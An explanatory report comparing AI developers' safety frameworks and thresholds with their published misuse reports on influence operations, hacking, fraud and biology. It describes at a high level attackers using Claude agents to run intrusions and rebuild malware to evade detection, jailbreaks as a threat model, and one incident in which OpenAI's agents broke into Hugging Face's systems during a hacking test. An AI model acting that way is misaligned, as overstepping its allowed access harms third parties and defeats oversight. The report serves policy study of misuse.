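# What AI Misuse Reports Revealed, Compared with Developers' Earlier Threat Models

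## Safety frameworks and misuse reports: what each document does

People use AI models to write scam messages, run fake social media accounts, break into computer networks and, in a few cases, pursue dangerous biology. The companies that build the most widely used models include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. These companies publish two kinds of document about misuse. A safety framework sets out a company's policy on severe risks, including which risks it tracks and what it will do once its models become capable enough to cause them. A misuse report, also called a threat intelligence report, describes malicious users the company has already found and removed. After nearly three years of misuse reports, there is enough evidence to compare the forecasts in the frameworks with the misuse that companies have found.

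The safety frameworks came before the misuse reports. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. They work in roughly the same way. Staff start with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, with what help from AI, and how bad the result would be. They use it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards, and they test new models against that threshold. One threshold is whether a model could give a person with basic scientific training serious help towards making a biological weapon. It applies even if nobody has tried this, because the test measures what the model can do rather than what customers do with it. The frameworks also focus on harms far more severe than a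 romance scam.

A usage policy is much broader than a safety framework. It sets out what customers may do with a model now, whatever the model's abilities, and the company enforces it by blocking requests and banning accounts. Someone who uses a weak, old model to draft a fraudulent email breaks the usage policy, even though the model has not reached any of the framework's capability thresholds.

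Misuse reports grow out of that enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that had broken the company's usage policies since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases in seven areas: hacking, influence operations (deceptive efforts to shape public opinion, usually by people who hide who they are), surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it gains similar abilities). Developers' safety frameworks also cover hacking and biology, but ordinary fraud falls only under their usage policies.

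Misuse reports are supposed to inform safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its safety teams use what they learn from banned accounts to improve their threat modelling, so misuse they did not predict should lead them to revise their threat models.

### The main reports

OpenAI describes itself as the first AI laboratory to publish reports of this kind. These are the main ones from February 2024 to November 2026:

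- 14 February 2024: Microsoft and OpenAI, in paired posts on state-linked hackers who had used OpenAI's models.
- 30 May 2024: OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).
- October 2024: OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), with a count of more than 20 operations and networks since January.
- January 2025: Google's first report on the misuse of Gemini.
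- 21 February 2025: Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues' *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for OpenAI.
- March 2025: Anthropic.
- June 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), with ten cases, from fake job applicants to a text-message scam.
- August 2025: Anthropic.
- October 2025: OpenAI, with the count of 40 networks.
- November 2025: Google Threat Intelligence Group, on malware that calls on language models while it runs; and Anthropic, on a hacking campaign that AI carried out largely by itself.
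- February 2026: Google, on early interest in AI agents among attackers; and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).
- 11 May 2026: Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).
- 10 June 2026: OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).
- 31 July 2026: OpenAI, on a scam network in Cambodia.
- 25 August 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).
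- 8 September 2026: the autumn *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) from Google Threat Intelligence Group.
- September 2026: Anthropic, with the seven areas of harm.
- 8 October 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on Russian and Iranian campaigns.
- 16 November 2026: Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

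During 2026 OpenAI moved from long collections of cases towards shorter posts on one or two operations each.

### How a company makes a misuse report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's investigators describe much the same routine.

A case starts with a signal, which sometimes comes from the company's own monitoring. At OpenAI, this monitoring combines automated systems with human reviewers. In a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the investigators Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang said that much of the searching is now done by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps. An investigator describes the activity in rough terms, agents search for it, and a further check removes false alarms. Zhang starts the day with about five possible cases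 to review.

OpenAI also receives leads from other companies. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026) that WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead to a network in the Poipet area of Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI shares leads too. In late 2024, it told Meta about a Cambodian romance scam. Meta's staff found and removed far more accounts than OpenAI had sent them, then passed back indicators that led OpenAI to further scam centres.

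Investigation is the slow part, because most individual requests look harmless. Nimmo's example is a user who asks for a post supporting a political candidate. An American who has no time to write one is allowed to do this. An employee of a foreign police force who plans to publish the post under a fake American name is running an influence operation, but the model receives almost the same request from both. OpenAI calls this the gray zone, which also includes translation, code changes and website building. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour across accounts, such as the language of the prompts and the hours of activity. They must also try to disprove the case with a competing explanation, such as that the user is a citizen commenting at home for private reasons. An investigator then presents the evidence to colleagues and needs internal approval before acting, and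 some cases are dropped partway through this process.

Attribution means working out who is behind the accounts, and it often does not identify them by name. OpenAI judged that one of the two campaigns in its June 2026 report came from a private Chinese technology firm that worked for provincial governments, based partly on work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. It could not establish which institution the operators of the other campaign belonged to. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 cases, the company saw signs of a link between the Russian campaign and a known organisation but did not attribute it to a specific threat actor, meaning a person or group behind malicious activity. OpenAI identified nobody behind the Iranian campaign. Anthropic gives the actors it tracks a GTG number,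 short for Generative Threat Group, so that it can follow a group even if it does not know the group's real identity.

The company then bans the accounts, but the effect varies widely. One operation that OpenAI reported in October 2024 appeared to run hundreds of social media accounts through a single connection to OpenAI's models, and the ban silenced all of them for about ten weeks. A ban does less when the attacker uses someone else's credentials. Anthropic described criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's API key for an AI model and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

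Finally, the company adjusts its defences, including its safety classifiers (separate systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones), and shares technical indicators with other companies and, where relevant, with governments. It then publishes selected cases. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, which limits what they can show about misuse in general. OpenAI usually describes a case under fixed headings: the actor, the behaviour, what the model produced, and the impact.

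### What each company can see

OpenAI's investigators have a limited view, which Nimmo calls "our little slice of the AI world". They see what users typed into OpenAI's models and what the models returned. They often find the results by searching the open internet, but they miss much of what users do elsewhere.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scammers who report to a boss may have reasons to exaggerate.

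Users also move between models. The operation that fell silent for ten weeks came back with text from another source, and some months later Anthropic reported that it had also caught and banned the operation. Nimmo said in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) that OpenAI could not see where the operators went next. If a group runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, neither company has any record of it.

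The part of an operation that a developer sees can still reveal a lot, because people paste their working documents into chatbots. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, and OpenAI's investigators learned from them that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without the model's help in planning it.

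Anthropic works from a similar position, except that many of its 2026 attackers used Claude as an agent inside their operations. Its staff could therefore follow the steps of a break-in as well as the preparation for it. They counted more than 20 organisations that one Russian espionage group had targeted. A developer learns more about an attack when its own model carries it out. That probably makes agent-run operations look more complete in the published record than ones where the attacker only took some code from a chatbot.

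Google can also find misuse through Mandiant, a firm it owns that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Google's May 2026 report drew on Mandiant's investigations as well as on Gemini and Google's own research. CyberInsider listed the September report's sources as Mandiant's cases, Google's tracking of known threat actors, and activity that Google's platform defences had detected. Google's analysts can begin with a damaged network, or with a piece of malware found in circulation, and work back to the AI behind it, including AI that Google did not make. When the attacker used a rival's model, Google can examine whatever traces the attacker left behind, but it generally lacks the full exchange of prompts and answers.

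### Comparing a case with a forecast

A threat model is a claim about people, methods and consequences, so a real case can match it on one point and contradict it on another. Each case can be compared with the model on four separate points: who acted and with what skill; whether the AI gave advice, produced material, or carried out steps itself; how new the method was; and what harm resulted.

An attacker's skill matters because much of the worry about AI concerns people who could not have done the damage without it. Investigators used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a capable, well-funded attacker. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that this inference no longer holds, after a politically motivated hacker with stolen keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against many victims. Investigators now have to judge skill from other evidence,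 such as an operator's mistakes or the questions the operator needs to ask.

The AI's role has changed faster than anything else in the record. In one malware case from October 2025, OpenAI found that the user had taken code from ChatGPT but had not run any part of the operation through it. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that the AI had executed or coordinated the work in most of the hacking cases it described, usually through an agent scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and divides work among several agents. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

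Novelty is separate from autonomy, because an agent can carry out a very old trick. OpenAI wrote that its October 2026 influence cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. By contrast, the Russian group in Anthropic's report had agents that detected when security products recognised its malware and then rebuilt it, which shortened a cycle that used to take attackers time and money.

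OpenAI measures the harm from influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts. It put its June 2026 cases in Category One, the lowest, and the Russian campaign of August at the lower end of Category Three. The usual measures for hacking are the numbers of records stolen and organisations affected. None of these measures shows how much the AI contributed. Anthropic calls this contribution "uplift", meaning how much more harm, speed or scale an actor gets with AI than without it. Estimating uplift requires comparing a real attack with a hypothetical one carried out without AI, so the estimates rest on judgement even where the damage is well documented.

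Companies revise their safety frameworks, sometimes heavily, so a misuse case can test only the forecasts in the version that was current when it happened. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 listed persuasion among the severe risks it tracked, but in April 2025 the company removed it and left it to its usage policies and other rules. An influence operation from May 2024 can therefore test OpenAI's forecast about AI persuasion, but an identical operation from October 2025 cannot, because OpenAI was no longer making that forecast. Judging every case by the newest version would credit a company with foresight it gained only after the event, or hide a prediction it made early and later dropped.

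A misuse case should be compared with the safety framework in force when the activity took place, which may be well before the report was published. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity as far back as December 2025, and a case from that month should be compared with the framework in force then. The comparison should also take into account which model was used, because companies set safeguards model by model. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found none of the misuse in that report on its Fable or Mythos-class models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so their cases test the safeguards on those models.

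## What developers expected misuse to look like

In February 2018, more than five years before any company had a safety framework, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published detailed forecasts of AI misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* looked about five years ahead. It expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people would attempt them against more targets. It also expected some attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and a general shift towards attacks that were finely targeted and hard to attribute. One of its main examples was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. The need to research each victim limits how many people a criminal can target, and a model that did the research and the writing would remove that limit. The report covered surveillance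 as prominently as hacking, warning that states could use AI to analyse the data they collect on their citizens and to produce targeted propaganda.

A year later, in February 2019, similar worries led OpenAI to release only a small version of its new text generator, GPT-2. It feared that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fake social media posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and when it released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Those nine months could not show whether the fears were exaggerated or GPT-2 wrote too badly to be useful to propagandists.

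In January 2023 Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser and colleagues, from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, published a more careful forecast about propaganda, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected the lower cost of generating text to bring in new actors and to favour firms that sell propaganda for hire. Operators could run more accounts and try new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with individual users in real time. The writing would sound more like a native speaker's and would be harder to detect, since investigators often find a network by searching for the same paragraph posted under many names. They left open which groups would invest in the technology and how soon.

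These forecasts were largely about familiar crimes and deceptions on a larger scale. The later safety frameworks were about catastrophe, so they did not cover most of what the forecasts had described.

### The versions, and how bad a harm has to be

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy most often. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023 and the second to 15 October 2024, followed by two smaller revisions in spring 2025 and a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026. The newest version that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December was 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Since the rewrite, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to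 following alone.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has only High and Critical. Models rated High need sufficient safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development.

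Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The first version, preserved in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, defined them as levels "at which models may pose severe risks". The April 2026 version added a second type, tracked capability levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed this change but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

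The companies define severe harm differently, but all of them set the threshold very high. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk. The law sets a lower threshold. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

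### Biology: a novice and a known weapon

The companies agreed most closely about biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model High if it gave meaningfully better help that let "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. An introductory undergraduate biology course counted as basic training. Helping existing experts make a known weapon rated only Medium, which did not prevent release. OpenAI reasoned that these people already had the expertise and a reputation.

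The 2025 version still covers help to novices but uses a stricter comparison. A High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Repeating what a search engine could already find therefore does not count. OpenAI expects such a model to make terrorist attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. A Critical model would help an expert develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous class on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list, or would complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI says that level of capability could lead to millions of deaths.

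Anthropic's October 2024 policy also had a novice threshold. The threshold now covers significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for a much stronger actor, a state weapons programme with moderate resources. By July 2026 it had replaced that actor with a team that has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. The revised threshold concerns whether a model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is the best AI models of 2023, and the harm must be at least on the scale of COVID-19.

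When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it explained that its novice threat model involves large numbers of people getting dangerous help through unguarded access to a model. It thought they were more likely to get such access through a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft of the model. Its safeguards therefore include safety classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and threat intelligence on new ones.

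The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described the same two actors, a non-expert developing a known biological threat and an expert with a doctorate developing a new one. In February 2025, the company replaced the non-expert with an actor who had few resources and defined the harm as a mass-casualty event. In September 2025, it expanded the description to include actors with moderate resources.

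In the biological cases that Anthropic published in 2026, the users to look for are therefore students or small groups with little training. A trained scientist who used a model to save time would fit the Medium level that OpenAI has since deleted.

### Hacking: how much the model does alone

For hacking, OpenAI set its levels mainly by how much of an attack a model could carry out. Under the 2023 framework, a Low model helped only with tasks such as translation and data analysis. A Medium model made attackers much more productive, for example by saving more than half their time on key tasks. OpenAI noted that these attackers included low-level groups, possibly working for states, that relied on phishing and tools they had bought. A High model could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a complete operation from a detailed plan. A Critical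 model could devise and execute a new strategy by itself, given only a goal. A model also counted as Critical if it could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, "across all software projects".

In April 2025, OpenAI made its two upper levels, High and Critical, easier to reach. A model now reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The definition of Critical previously referred to "all software projects" and now refers to many hardened, real-world critical systems. OpenAI also deleted the Low and Medium levels because it had not used them operationally.

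That deletion removed the most ordinary threat, a human attacker who works faster with AI. The malware author in OpenAI's October 2025 report, who took code from ChatGPT and ran the operation elsewhere, would have fitted somewhere between Low and Medium in the 2023 text, but nothing in the 2025 text describes such a person. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, objected at the time that the new High level depended on automation, although AI might "massively boost humans" well before that. It also predicted that small-scale misuse would probably happen, and be noticed, before anything large. OpenAI's legal-compliance framework does include the ordinary attacker in its lowest cyber tier, which covers material technical help to active operations that use known methods, including campaigns against several organisations.

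OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, though it thought they soon would be. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High for hacking. All the hacking that OpenAI reported in 2024 and 2025 therefore involved models that it placed below the High threshold. Later that year, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model met the Critical threshold, after the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

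Google DeepMind's first cyber thresholds were unusual because one of them involved weak targets. It applied to a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The other applied to a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. A criminal who has an AI agent attack badly protected companies on its own fits the first threshold well but hardly fits OpenAI's levels. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a measure of cost, based on whether a model could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. The September 2025 wording is more general and covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

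### How Anthropic handled hacking without a threshold

Anthropic has never set a formal capability threshold for hacking. Its 2023 policy mentioned cyberattacks as an area where AI might one day become the main source of risk to national security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, including sophisticated destructive attacks, chains of zero-days, complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests before or after release, and consider restricting access to models with advanced abilities. But unlike a bad test result for biological weapons, one for cyber operations did not automatically require stronger safeguards. This was still the policy in September 2025, when hackers used Claude in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed that November.

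The 2026 rewrite did not add a cyber threshold. Of the four thresholds in version 3.4, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers AI that automates research. The research threshold comes closest to covering hacking. If a model reaches it, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That would include a catastrophic cyberattack, but the trigger is progress in research, not skill at breaking into networks.

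In practice, though, Anthropic had strict controls on hacking by October 2026. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on the company's generally available models that "block most cyber work", including some legitimate work. Security professionals who pass its checks can apply for one of three levels of wider access. For the previous six months, a separate programme, Project Glasswing, had given Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software.

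Anthropic had cyber safeguards even without a threshold, but its policy does not state publicly, in advance, what level of ability requires them. This lets Anthropic adapt its controls faster, but it leaves outsiders without a cyber forecast as definite as OpenAI's to compare with the hacking cases Anthropic reported. They have only the 2024 list of abilities the company thought worth investigating.

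### OpenAI's tests for tracking a risk

The 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the clearest account of why a company tracks some harms and not others. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk passes all five of these tests:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
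- **Severe:** the harm could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it once it has begun.

Fraud has an obvious causal path, and a company could test how well a model writes scam messages. It might even count as net new, since the wording covers an existing crime whose cost has changed. The main obstacle is severity, because a network that takes thousands of dollars a day falls far short of hundreds of billions. Fraud worldwide costs far more, but no single operator or model causes all of it. Most scams also fail the last test, because the losses build up gradually and banks, police and platforms can interrupt them.

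OpenAI's definition of severe harm fits surveillance badly because it counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A government that uses a model to sort through posts by dissidents may deprive people of their privacy or freedom, which the definition doesn't mention. If the government then kills or tortures thousands of them, the harm is certainly severe. But police states did that long before 2021, so OpenAI would have to show that AI made repression possible on a new scale. Some of this harm is irreversible, and there is a plausible case for tracking it, but OpenAI neither makes that case in the framework nor explains there why it leaves surveillance out.

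Anthropic's policy has no comparable list of tests. Anthropic says this policy is about catastrophic risks and that its Usage Policy and societal impacts research deal with other concerns, so fraud and surveillance fall outside the first policy too.

OpenAI tracks risks even before real cases occur. It writes that a new and severe risk may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". For the same reason, it tests models under conditions that favour the attacker, with refusals almost entirely removed and the best available scaffolds, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may achieve later. A lack of cases in a misuse report is therefore weak evidence against these forecasts.

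A misuse case did not prompt the latest revision either. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to extend its framework, citing early evidence that Astra might be Critical and an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. On 1 September the company was still using the Critical threshold from April 2025.

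### Persuasion: OpenAI removes it, Google DeepMind adds it

In 2023 OpenAI graded models' persuasiveness against that of humans. A model rated Medium would be as persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI expected such a model to help with biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, "typical scams" and spear phishing, much like "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". A High model would be as persuasive as someone who can change the politics of a whole country, and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

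The Medium level describes misuse much like the scams and propaganda in the later reports. OpenAI had foreseen cheap fraud and propaganda but did not consider them a reason to withhold a model. It was prepared to release models rated Medium, and in 2024 it released GPT-4o with that rating for persuasion.

OpenAI removed the whole persuasion category in April 2025, explaining that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but it pointed to its definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main one. It would rely instead on its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of influence operations. The change also removed fraud from the framework, since the 2023 text had mentioned scams under persuasion.

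Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The full threshold adds that the change happens over the course of interactions with the model and leads to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind does not specify an actor, but the target is a person in conversation with the model rather than a stranger who scrolls past a fake account's post.

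Google DeepMind's experiments, described in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), follow that idea. Staff recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions: material without AI, a model not explicitly told to steer them, or a model explicitly told to do so. Afterwards, staff measured attitudes again and checked whether behaviour had changed. The study covered both how well manipulation worked and how often the model attempted it. The company still called the new level "exploratory".

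OpenAI has since used the same word in its legal-compliance framework, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and this time explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. The framework's section on risk tiers sets out detailed levels for hacking and biology but gives none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

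The two companies are thus closer than their 2025 decisions suggest, but they still disagree about whether anyone can usefully measure the danger before release. OpenAI's position makes sense for networks of fake accounts, where the result depends on reach and reputation as well as on the text, and where most operations have found few readers. Those operations provide little evidence about Google DeepMind's forecast, because hardly any of their targets had a long conversation with a model. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments, and its 2026 policy has no threshold for it.

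### Expectations by company, risk and date

The table shows the thresholds that matter most for comparison with real cases. For OpenAI, it shows the High level because that is the first level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The table lists an actor or target only where the company specified one.

| Company and date | Risk | Assumed actor | What the AI does | Target and severity |
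|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Biology (with chemical, nuclear and radiological) | Anyone with basic training | Gives meaningfully better help in creating a threat | Open target; many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Hacking | Attackers of many skill levels | Develops valuable exploits, or carries out a detailed plan, without human help | Hardened targets |
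| OpenAI, December 2023 | Persuasion | Open | Persuades as well as a country-wide change agent | Elections and democratic outcomes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biology | Non-expert, or expert with a doctorate | Helps the non-expert with known threats and the expert with new ones | Open target; severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Hacking | Amateur, or any user of a fully automated model | Enables sophisticated attacks, or automates opportunistic ones | Critical infrastructure, or organisations with limited security |
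| Anthropic, October 2024 | Biology (with chemical, nuclear and radiological) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Open target; catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Hacking | Open | Enhances or automates sophisticated attacks | Investigation only, no threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry | Novice with a basic relevant background | Gives meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Terrorist attacks with known agents |
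| OpenAI, April 2025 | Hacking | Open | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks | Reasonably hardened targets; far more attacks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion | None | No longer tracked | Left to usage policies and investigations |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Open | Changes beliefs and behaviour through interaction | People in high-stakes contexts; severe scale |
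| OpenAI, legal-compliance framework | Harmful manipulation | People running influence operations or election interference | Supports campaigns to manipulate opinion | Public opinion and democratic processes; no detailed tiers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Open target; catastrophic damage |
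| Anthropic, July 2026 | New chemical and biological weapons | Well-funded team with recent doctorates | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Open target; at least the scale of COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Hacking and persuasion | None | No threshold | Left to other policies and safeguards |

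## Influence operations: more output, little audience

Developers worried that propagandists would use AI to flood public debate with mass-produced text or to persuade people in one-on-one conversations. The influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described since 2024 did produce a lot of text, but few people read most of it, and operators hardly ever had a model argue with a real person. They used models for routine office work such as drafting, translation, formatting and writing reports for their superiors.

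### From the order to the progress report

People who run influence operations are often following someone else's orders. In late 2025, ChatGPT users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere ran a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI linked the Pakistani user to an actor for hire. This user asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates.

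The operators invent people to present their messages. One of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 blamed AI data centres for rising American electricity bills, and its operators posed as Americans from many backgrounds. To reach Chinese people overseas, they posed as immigrant students, mothers, clerks and investors. A Russian operator wrote about African politics as "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The author photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

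Drafting and translation make up most of the work that developers see. Operators typically write prompts in Russian or Chinese and ask for text in English, Spanish or German. Some ask for content in bulk. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned asked for 50 tweets at a time. One person in Bangladesh used a program that requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts in each batch, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." The output was used in livestreams for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024.

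Operators post the results through fake accounts, pages and websites, and often fake the audience too. In the Rudnev campaign, they used some ChatGPT accounts to generate articles and others to generate readers' comments to post under them. A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake X accounts and a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views for the prime minister's account.

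Finally, influence operators have to report their results to a client or boss. One Russian group used ChatGPT mainly for these reports. People who write such reports want to look successful, and according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian group sometimes took credit for events it had not caused.

### How far the operations spread

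Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. Category One covers activity that stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, an operation typically appears on several platforms but finds little audience beyond its own accounts. Category Three requires signs that real communities on several platforms have picked up the operation, and Category Four means mainstream media have carried it. An operation reaches Category Five when a prominent person amplifies or responds to it, and Category Six when it calls for violence or leads to a policy response or other concrete action.

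OpenAI's first five cases, in May 2024, came from Russia (two), China, Iran and Israel. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none scored above Category Two. Two cases in October 2025 were also in Category Two, according to the security company Anvilogic. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described the return of a Russian operation that resembled the work of a marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) described a small Chinese network that posted about the South China Sea, Hong Kong and American politics.

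The more successful operations mostly got their articles into established news outlets. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media, the first time it had seen a Chinese actor do so. A year later OpenAI put two operations at the low end of Category Four because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published their articles. The operations' own Facebook pages did badly, and a typical post in the Rudnev campaign received fewer than ten reactions.

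In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating, to the Russian group that mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

| Operation | Published | Category | Furthest known spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from four countries | May 2024 | None above Two | Little beyond their own accounts | Dark Reading |
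| Stop News; Nine-emdash Line | October 2025 | Two | Several platforms, little real engagement | Anvilogic |
| Rudnev campaign | February 2026 | Low Four | Argentine news sites | OpenAI |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | February 2026 | Low Four | African news sites | OpenAI |
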